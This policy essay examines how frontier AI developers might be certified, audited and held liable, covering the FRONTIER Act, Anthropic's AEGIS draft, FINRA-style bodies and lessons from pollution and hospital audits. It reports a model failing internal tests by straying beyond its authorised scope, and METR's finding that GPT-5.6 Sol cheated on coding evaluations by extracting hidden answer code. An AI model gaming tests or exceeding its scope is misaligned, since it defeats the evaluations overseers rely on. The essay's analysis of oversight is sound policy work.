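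Anthropic had no legal shield when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it did not make the change to keep one. The change also does not prove that its models became more dangerous, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. Anthropic's duties in California may not have changed either, because it had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a document that the attorney general may have no power to enforce.

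OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case. The company had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026 but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A developer can evidently shelve a release because of its own tests, at considerable commercial cost and without any promise of immunity. That weakens the argument that developers need legal protection before they will act on bad results.

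OpenAI's decision to shelve one model is still weak evidence that developers can be trusted to write the standard. Its managers may have followed a written rule or used their own judgement, and if they used judgement, they could decide differently next time. Outsiders are also much less likely to hear about it when a company releases a model despite worrying results.

If SB 3444 had been law and OpenAI had released the model, and a critical harm had followed, the test results would have been the victims' best evidence of recklessness. A developer in that position has a good reason to hold the model back. It also has a reason to design tests that are less likely to find the problem, and SB 3444 would have let developers design their own tests.

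## A supervised industry body for frontier AI

Stockbrokers in the United States help to write their own rules through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a public agency's supervision. That supervision is much closer than what SB 3444 would have imposed on AI developers. In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and the press reported that the Treasury secretary had helped to develop another plan.

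### How FINRA works

Most firms that trade securities for the American public have to join FINRA, an industry-funded body with more than 3,000 member firms. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's board has 10 industry governors and 12 public governors, who may not have material business ties to a member.

Suppose FINRA wants to restrict how brokers sell a risky investment to pensioners. Its staff write a rule and send it to the SEC, which normally invites public comments before approving or rejecting it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules. Once the new rule takes effect, it binds every member, including those that opposed it. If FINRA's examiners find that a broker broke the rule, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the broker. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

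FASB, the private board that sets accounting standards, has a narrower job because it does not inspect or punish companies. But its standards take effect without the SEC's approval.

Unlike the voluntary schemes in Ohio and California, FINRA's rules are mandatory and give brokers no safe harbour for complying. If a customer accuses a broker of negligence, compliance is only evidence that the broker took care. A frontier developer that belonged to a similar body would have to meet that body's safety standard, and would gain no extra protection in court unless a legislature added some.

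### The two plans of July 2026

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Under the proposal, as described in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

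杨's Chinese-language account of both plans, *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, adds that a panel of independent technical experts would review the models and that the industry would supply the money and computing power. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the idea.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with the industry's input (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The regulator would answer to the SEC, and the technology and finance industries would both help write its safety standards. It was unclear which tests the regulator would run or how much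 the SEC would do.

Both plans followed a confusing few weeks for developers. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. A permanent body would at least give developers a procedure they could prepare for. As these accounts describe them, neither plan would give a developer that passed the tests a presumption or safe harbour in a lawsuit.

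### Where the plans stood in December

Hassabis wanted his proposed body to be operating before the end of 2026, according to Thomas. By December it did not appear to have started work, and the White House did not appear to have adopted the Treasury plan. Developers could set up a voluntary body without Congress, but requiring them to join would take a law.

The administration had meanwhile settled for a looser arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it cannot change what an injured person has to prove. A developer that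 kept its promises could tell a jury so, but the accord gives it no presumption or safe harbour.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the SEC, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to review AI's risks and existing laws. It could still recommend an industry body. Clayton knows from the SEC how such bodies work, but he has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI.

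### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would instead have the Commerce Department license or supervise outside evaluators, without giving developers their own rule-writing body.

Their first text, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was a 269-page discussion draft released in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It extended Illinois's idea of independent audits, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes, but would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could displace three states' laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework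 anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would displace state laws.

In July they produced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks after public comment. Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years would have to follow their published frameworks and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance.

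The largest developers, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years, would also need an IVO, a private verifier like those in Ohio's bill, licensed by the under secretary. Unlike the annual auditor, the IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough. It would propose its own tests and measures when it applied for a licence, and the under secretary would have to find every part of its plan adequate. The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but does not explain how to compare, for example, faster drug research with a small chance of a nerve agent attack.

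Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's monitoring for cyberattacks is too weak and recommends a better system. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the IVO has another week to assess the answer. The bill itself does not require the developer to carry out the recommendation, though the under secretary's regulations could. If the IVO thinks the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day.

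Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, the AEGIS Act, which Politico first reported on in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a similar system of outside evaluators and a 72-hour deadline for reporting imminent risks. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model.

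| | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | Commerce sets minimum rules; IVOs propose tests for its approval | Developers write safety frameworks; the rules for evaluators' tests are not public |
| Who approves the evaluators | Commerce licenses IVOs | Evaluators register with Commerce |
| Who hires and pays them | The developer hires them | The developer may pay them, if the fee does not depend on the result |
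| Who can stop a release | The commerce secretary, subject to later court review | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Presumption or safe harbour for developers | None | None reported |
| State laws overridden | Duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Rules on the same three subjects |

Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from a repeat of June's improvised restrictions, which is presumably part of its appeal to Anthropic, but it could also take up valuable time. The FRONTIER Act addresses the concern about improvised restrictions by making the secretary's orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

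Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the AEGIS text as an early, private draft. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* mentions another draft in the Senate, by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

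### Nobody is asking for a presumption

The FRONTIER Act contains no presumption or safe harbour for developers. If terrorists used a model to kill 300 people, the victims' families could sue its developer under ordinary state law, and a favourable report from an IVO would count only as evidence.

However, the bill would protect the IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the claimant proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. If a cyberattack did $2 billion of damage to property but hurt nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO even if it had lied about its tests.

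This protection may encourage firms to become IVOs, since one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them, but it also removes a reason to test carefully. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts limited protection for evaluators while government examiners check the same risks, but would withdraw it once the public had to rely mainly on the private evaluators.

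ARI would give developers no immunity, safe harbour or presumption, whatever the result of an examination. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also rejects all three as an automatic reward for complying with federal rules. Anthropic says the AEGIS draft represents that framework's proposals. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint accepts liability for severe harms with no "blanket safe harbor", though that wording leaves room for a narrower one. The companies that would gain most from a federal presumption have not asked for one in these documents. They may think it unpopular, or care more about replacing state laws.

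States might still be able to offer a safe harbour. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers in the three areas listed in the table, which would probably displace much of California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. But a law that rewards voluntary certification arguably imposes no obligation. If so, Ohio could give a developer near-immunity even though Congress had chosen not to.

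### What the Constitution allows

Congress cannot simply give a private body the power to regulate other people. The Supreme Court's leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), concerned a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half of its miners agree on maximum working hours for the whole industry. Coal companies paid a 15% tax on their sales, but those that joined the scheme got nine-tenths of it back.

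The Court struck the law down, partly because it let companies regulate their competitors, whose interests might be opposed to theirs. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

Congress then passed another coal law, which let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices and a federal commission approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission set the prices and the producers only assisted it. A private body may therefore help regulate as long as it remains subordinate to a public agency.

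Judges have recently disagreed about how much control that requires. In 2020 Congress allowed a private horseracing authority to write safety and anti-doping rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress responded by letting the FTC change the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the amended rulemaking arrangement but struck down the authority's enforcement powers, because the authority could investigate and punish people with too little FTC control. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits had upheld those powers, partly because the FTC could review penalties afterwards.

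In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth and Eighth Circuits to reconsider their rulings in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about telephone subsidies. A private company estimates how much money the subsidies need, and its figures take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the scheme because the commission had the final say.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another federal appeals court held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast enforcement procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. An expelled brokerage can hardly stay in business, so a later victory at the SEC might come too late.

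### Automatic effect for a private AI standard

Suppose Congress passed a law like Ohio's bill, under which a developer that met the current standard of a private AI body could lose a lawsuit only if the claimant had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct. The body's standard for cyberattacks allows a model to complete up to 5% of a set of test tasks. On 1 March the body raises the limit to 20%, and no official reviews the change. On 2 March an attacker shuts down a hospital using a model that scored 15%. The hospital probably can't win its lawsuit against the developer by proving ordinary negligence, as it could have before the limit was raised.

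The developer would argue that *Carter Coal* is different because the coal law pressed companies to obey their competitors, whereas nobody has to meet this standard, and Congress itself decided the legal effect of meeting it. The hospital would answer that it never joined the body, and that an industry with an interest in paying less had reduced the hospital's legal rights. The hospital seems to have the better argument when meeting the standard gives a developer near-immunity. If meeting it were only evidence, a jury would decide how much weight to give it, and Congress would be delegating little public power.

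Congress could avoid most of the problem by naming a fixed edition of the standard. It could also require an agency to approve each new edition and let the agency change it, as in *Sunshine*. The telephone case suggests that Congress could even let a new edition take effect if the agency did not object within a short period. But an agency without the staff to understand the 20% limit would then approve it by doing nothing, so the rule might be lawful without protecting anyone.

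Hassabis's plan would raise a harder legal question once passing the tests became a condition of release, because a private body could then cost a developer billions of dollars by refusing to clear a model. After *Alpine*, Congress would be wise to have an agency review the refusal before it took effect, or to let the agency itself suspend the release while it decided. The FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft carry less legal risk on this point because private evaluators only report their findings, and a public official or judge issues any order.

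These cases limit Congress, but state constitutions have their own rules, some of them strict. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for its work against an insect pest. A claimant might cite that decision against a Texas law that gave automatic effect to a private AI standard.

### The argument over self-regulation

Supporters of an industry body mostly argue that it could act faster and hire better experts than an ordinary agency. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. Congress could let an ordinary agency pay that much, charge the industry for it and skip the usual delays in rulemaking, but he observes that it never does. Congress has, however, repeatedly given such freedoms to supervised private bodies in finance, electricity and horseracing.

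He also answers the objection that developers would write weak rules, or none. The supervising agency could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate, so developers would have a reason to act first.

The threat is credible only if the supervisor knows enough to write the rule. The SEC has more experience supervising industry bodies than any other agency, but Thomas doubts that it has the technical knowledge or security clearances to assess models for cyber or biological risks. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre.

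The Cato Institute thinks that a single powerful body would not remain self-regulating for long. When Congress set up the SEC in 1934, it left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. In 1975, after the exchanges and brokers' bodies had proved inadequate, Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change their rules. Cato thinks some of this was justified, but each new layer of approval and appeal removes some of the speed that made self-regulation attractive. The constitutional cases also favour closer government supervision.

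Cato would instead create several specialised evaluation bodies, each under an agency with expertise in its subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Only public officials could make the most coercive decisions, which are blocking a release and imposing a penalty. However, a model that could help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons would need approval from two sets of evaluators, and developers would look for the most lenient one. Cato proposes a common federal minimum to address this.

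### A club of five

An industry body also needs enough members that no single firm has much influence. FINRA's 10 industry governors represent more than 3,000 firms, whereas Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. A board with 10 industry seats could give each developer two.

Thomas proposes that independent governors hold a majority on the board and that industry seats be filled by election, so that no developer owns one. If the board has seven independent governors and five from industry, the industry governors can still win any vote by voting together and persuading two of the independents. If five developers elect each industry governor by majority vote, any three of them can fill all five seats by cooperating.

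He would also require each new independent governor to win a majority of both the industry governors and the independent ones. The rule is meant to select people whom developers respect, but it would let three industry governors block a candidate they considered too strict. They could not appoint a friend without the independents' agreement, so the board would be more likely to become cautious than to fall under industry control.

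Thomas expects developers to want their rivals examined, because every rule burdens some firms more than others. That is plausible for a rule on protecting models from theft if one developer already has excellent security. But all five developers would have a reason to oppose a rule that delayed everyone's releases by three months, and there would be no smaller members to outvote them.

A strong independent board and a willing supervisor could impose the rule anyway. But the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, as Thomas notes. Thomas relies on the private board to keep politics out, but the Constitution requires the supervisor to have the final say over the board's rules, so a president who disliked a strict rule could have the supervisor reject it. Thomas would make this harder by requiring the supervisor to give reasons that a court could review.

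Nguyen and colleagues would avoid the membership problem by excluding developers from writing the standards. Neutral funders outside the industry would pay for that work, developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. ARI would have the government write every standard but let developers contribute evidence. Either arrangement would lose some of the inside knowledge that Thomas values, though developers could still supply it as witnesses.

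The small number of developers also weakens the case for handing the work to a private body. FINRA spares the SEC from inspecting thousands of brokers, but a government team could examine five developers itself, and Khan suggests that this might be faster and more independent. The strongest remaining argument for an industry body is that it could pay its engineers properly, but Congress could let the government do the same.

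## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 813 and both federal drafts let a developer pay the organisation that assesses it. If a court or regulator is to presume anything from an audit, it matters whether the auditor could afford to lose the developer's business over an unfavourable finding.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

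Factories paid about $480 for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost roughly $800. Many auditors were probably reporting some readings they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible factories around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

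- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

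Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their boilers. Some 73% of the reports put the factory just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% exceeded the limit.

Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where rechecks found only 14%.

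Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the new system, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest firms.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

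The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. They faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in more than 70% of cases when it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

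Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, rechecks or accuracy bonuses each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but they began at the same time for every factory in the new system. The researchers also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody rechecked them, and factories that chose their own auditors would still look for lenient ones even if there were rechecks. The trial's results therefore would not support an AI law that adopted only one of these measures.

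### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a private agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond usually chooses the agency and pays it. US federal rules used to give many of these opinions legal effect.

The SEC's Regulation M restricts trading by banks and others helping to sell a new security, to stop them from manipulating its price. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Eliminates Credit Rating References from Rules on Market Manipulation*, the rule exempted certain bonds if a recognised agency rated them investment grade. The Federal Reserve used ratings mostly in its capital requirements for banks, as Orrick's *Section 939A* notes. An issuer that bought a rating was therefore also buying legal advantages, which it would get whether or not the rating was right.

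Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky home loans. When borrowers defaulted, investors and banks that had trusted the ratings took heavy losses. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, recalled that federal regulations had sometimes required the use of ratings, and the ratings had turned out to be "highly misleading".

Some evidence suggests that payment affected the rating agencies' judgment, though they may have made honest mistakes about house prices. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

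Congress responded with Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required every federal agency to replace the references to credit ratings in its rules with its own standard of creditworthiness, as CLMR's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. The SEC adopted the last of its six sets of changes only in June 2023, according to its *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M*. The Regulation M exemption now relies on credit risk models instead of ratings.

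Dodd-Frank removed much of the legal effect of credit ratings but left issuers paying for them. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to issuers of complex securities, but the final Act only ordered a study of the idea. Removing ratings from the rules that relied on them took thirteen years, which is a reason to put any presumption for AI standards in one statute, with a simple way to suspend it, before dozens of other rules come to depend on the same certificate.

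### Privacy seals and children's websites

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts how websites collect personal information from children under 13. A website can satisfy the rules by following a private programme's guidelines that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has approved. This safe harbour mainly protects websites from action by the regulator. Kelley Drye's *Privacy Certification Program Settles COPPA Violations with NYAG* says that websites may avoid government enforcement this way.

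TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals, ran one of these programmes, which the FTC approved in 2001. It also sold other seals, including one for compliance with an agreement on transferring personal data from Europe. TRUSTe claimed on its website that it rechecked its clients every year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of these annual checks between 2006 and January 2013.

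That number covers TRUSTe's whole seal business and does not show how many of the skipped checks were for children's websites. TRUSTe replied that the skipped checks made up less than 10% of its recertifications over the period, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

TRUSTe settled for $200,000, which is less than $200 for each skipped check. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, also banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required extra reporting on the children's programme. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that advocacy groups thought the terms too weak. The FTC's case depended on TRUSTe's public promise of annual checks, and would have been weaker if TRUSTe had promised only to check clients "periodically".

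New York's attorney general later brought a separate case about the children's programme. He alleged that TRUSTe had carried out some annual assessments without scanning clients' websites for forbidden tracking software, and that in others it had found trackers but hadn't told the client, or had accepted the client's assurance that they were legal. A regulator that only counted completed assessments would have missed these problems.

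### Hospital accreditation

An American hospital must meet federal conditions on matters such as patient care, records and fire safety to receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. A state agency can inspect the hospital, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to do so. If the hospital passes the accreditor's inspection, CMS can treat it as meeting the conditions, a status known as "deemed". Supporters of private AI certification want a similar arrangement with a regulator.

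About 82% of Medicare hospitals had deemed status in 2021, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The Joint Commission alone accredited more than four-fifths of them.

CMS used to send state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without telling them what the accreditor had found. In the 2019 fiscal year, the inspectors visited 99 hospitals and found serious deficiencies at 48. The accreditor had missed at least one at 42 of them. CMS reports a 42% disparity rate because it divides by all 99 hospitals, but the rate is 88% among hospitals with a serious deficiency. The next year, inspectors visited 40 hospitals before the pandemic stopped the programme, and accreditors had missed a serious deficiency at 18 of the 19 hospitals that had one.

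These figures probably make accreditors look somewhat worse than they were. An accreditor that found three serious problems and missed a fourth counted as having failed. Samples were small, and a hospital can change in 60 days, for instance if somebody blocks a fire exit. An older report by HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, also said the two sets of inspectors had used different standards. Still, it seems unlikely that so many hospitals developed serious problems within two months of a good inspection. Some of the problems were also not faults in the buildings. In 2019, the Joint Commission missed serious health and safety problems in 31% of the hospitals that inspectors revisited.

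CMS also scored accreditors on their administration. From 2017 to 2019, they averaged between 94% and 97% for notifying facilities of results on time. CMS later dropped these measures, recognising that they did not assess how well accreditors judged compliance. California may have a similar problem, because SB 813 does not require verifiers to report their findings.

In June 2026 CMS tightened its rules for accreditors, with effect from June 2027 (CMS, 2026). The new rules will limit the consulting that accreditors sell to the hospitals they inspect, and bar their staff from inspecting hospitals in which they or close relatives have an interest. An accreditor that performs badly will have to publish a plan to improve. Visits must be unannounced, because some accreditors had given away the date by coming in the same month each cycle or contacting the hospital about payment shortly beforehand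 (Fierce Healthcare, *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation organizations, limits fee-based consulting*).

The same rule ends the 60-day revisits and has state officials accompany accreditors on their inspections instead, partly to reduce the burden on hospitals, according to the AHA, the hospitals' trade association. This will show officials whether an accreditor's staff can find a serious problem while being watched, but not how they inspect when no official is present, which the revisits tested despite their faults.

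### What could be tried in AI

A legislature could begin by taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. For each audit, an agency could list the competent organisations, exclude any with a conflict of interest, and draw lots among the rest. The amount of work an auditor received would then not depend on how lenient it was.

Assignments should probably last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for fields in which auditors must spend a lot of time learning a client's business, and auditors would surely need that time to learn a frontier developer's systems. Developers would also worry about an auditor who learns their secrets and then moves to a rival.

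The agency could pay auditors from a common fund, financed by a compulsory levy on every developer like the one public companies pay to support the Financial Accounting Standards Board. In the earlier California example, a verifier stood to lose $2 million a year by upsetting one developer. With a common fund, it would receive the same $2 million whatever it reported. The fee would have to cover proper testing, or AI auditors would have the same reason to skimp on it as those in Gujarat.

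Rechecks would need to be redesigned for AI because there would be so few audits. In Gujarat, one audit team could take on 15 factories. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the team had a 96% chance of at least one recheck. An AI auditor with two clients would have only a 36% chance. Rechecking part of every audit would be better. If an auditor made 200 attempts to get a model to write attack code, a government team could repeat 40 of them, chosen after the auditor had reported.

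Unlike a hospital, an AI developer can preserve exactly what the auditor tested. If the second team then disagreed with the auditor, the cause could not be a change in the model, though it could still be chance or a difference in skill.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus rewarded auditors for matching a second measurement, which makes sense for soot but would be harder to copy for AI. An AI auditor paid to match a second team would have little reason to look for a danger that the other team was likely to miss. The agency could instead reduce the fee only when the second team found a serious problem that the auditor should have caught.

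Penalties also have to be small enough that the agency is willing to use them. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but this had not stopped them from filing false reports. If only three organisations could audit frontier models, striking one off would remove a third of the auditors, and developers waiting to release a model would urge the agency not to do it. For ordinary failures, repayment of the fee or a published correction plan would be a more credible penalty. Such penalties would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, because it would protect evaluators from most lawsuits over catastrophes.

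Finally, the agency could publish how often its rechecks contradicted each auditor's findings, as CMS does for named accreditors, while leaving out the details of successful attacks. This might backfire if developers still chose their auditors, because they could use the figures to pick those who missed the most. But Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more even in Gujarat's old market, so some clients may want an honest audit.

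### How far the pollution evidence carries over

The Gujarat trial is good evidence that the same auditor will report differently when somebody else chooses it, pays it and checks its work. However, the auditors in the trial mostly knew how to measure pollution correctly. They had standard equipment, a legal limit for each pollutant and a second reading to compare with their own. The reforms gave them reasons to report what they could already measure. An independent and well-paid AI auditor may still not know how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

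The evidence therefore applies best to audits that check whether a developer kept specific promises, because a second auditor can confirm the answer. Much of the annual audit under SB 315 is of this kind. The trial offers much less support for relying on an auditor's opinion that a model is safe enough to release.

The trial's results also depended on a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the trial, it cut off utilities at least once at about 10% of the factories. If officials rarely acted on AI audits, more honest reports might not change what developers did. The trial also lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and the people who recheck their work to start colluding.

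Frontier AI has too few developers for a similar experiment, but a state could run one on recruitment software, because many companies sell it and auditors can measure how often it selects applicants from different groups. The results would reveal little about auditing for biological weapons risks, but they would show whether assigning auditors and paying them centrally improves AI audits at all.

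The shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. Business groups told California's legislature that the AI auditing industry barely existed, whereas 42 firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat trial. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history shows this incentive is not enough without oversight. The Joint Commission also missed serious problems despite its dominance.

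If only two or three auditors are qualified, assigning one at random would have little advantage over letting an official choose, provided the developer had no say. Random assignment also wouldn't help if the auditor's staff hoped to work for the developer next year. A ban on taking such jobs would reduce the temptation to favour the developer, but might make it even harder to recruit auditors.

Better pay could bring in more auditors. The Gujarat trial attracted more auditors than it had factories for, probably because the fee was well above the market price. An AI fund would have to compete with AI developers for engineers.

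## Whether AI evaluations are reliable enough to support a presumption

Even an independent, well-paid auditor can only report what a test found, and a court or regulator would still have to decide what that finding proves.

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires staff to try 200 times to get a new model to write working attack code. An auditor confirms that they made all 200 attempts before the release and that every attempt failed. Checking that the developer followed its own rule is a procedural audit, and the test logs are mostly sufficient evidence for it. An outcome audit checks whether the model is safe, which here means whether real attackers would get useful help from it.

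The testers' 200 failed attempts are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Even if real attackers worked exactly like the testers, 200 failures would only rule out a success rate above about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers who made 10,000 attempts might still succeed 150 times. Real attackers may also be more skilled than the testers, or give the model better tools.

A single success would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have shown that the model can write such code. Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, but a presumption based on passing them depends on their ability to rule it out.

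Negligence depends on how much care a developer took, and a careful developer can still release a dangerous model. A procedural audit may therefore help a developer in court even if it proves little about the model. How much it should help depends on whether the tests could have found the danger. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers run other tests too, but a certificate based only on such benchmarks would not cover some of the dangers that legislators worry about most.

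### Three answers for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

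GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
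| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

If a state presumed reasonable care for any model with a time horizon below 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify under METR's standard method but fail under the other two. The choice of counting rule would therefore decide whether the presumption applied. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much programming a model can do honestly, but a model that finds hidden answers has shown some of the skill that worries a hospital's security staff. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability, because copying an answer does not show that it could have done a week's work.

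The state could require the whole confidence interval to fall below 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then fail under the standard method too, because its interval under that method reaches 40 hours. This rule is safer, but it would deny the presumption to any developer whose model the tests could not measure precisely, and those models may soon include all the most capable ones.

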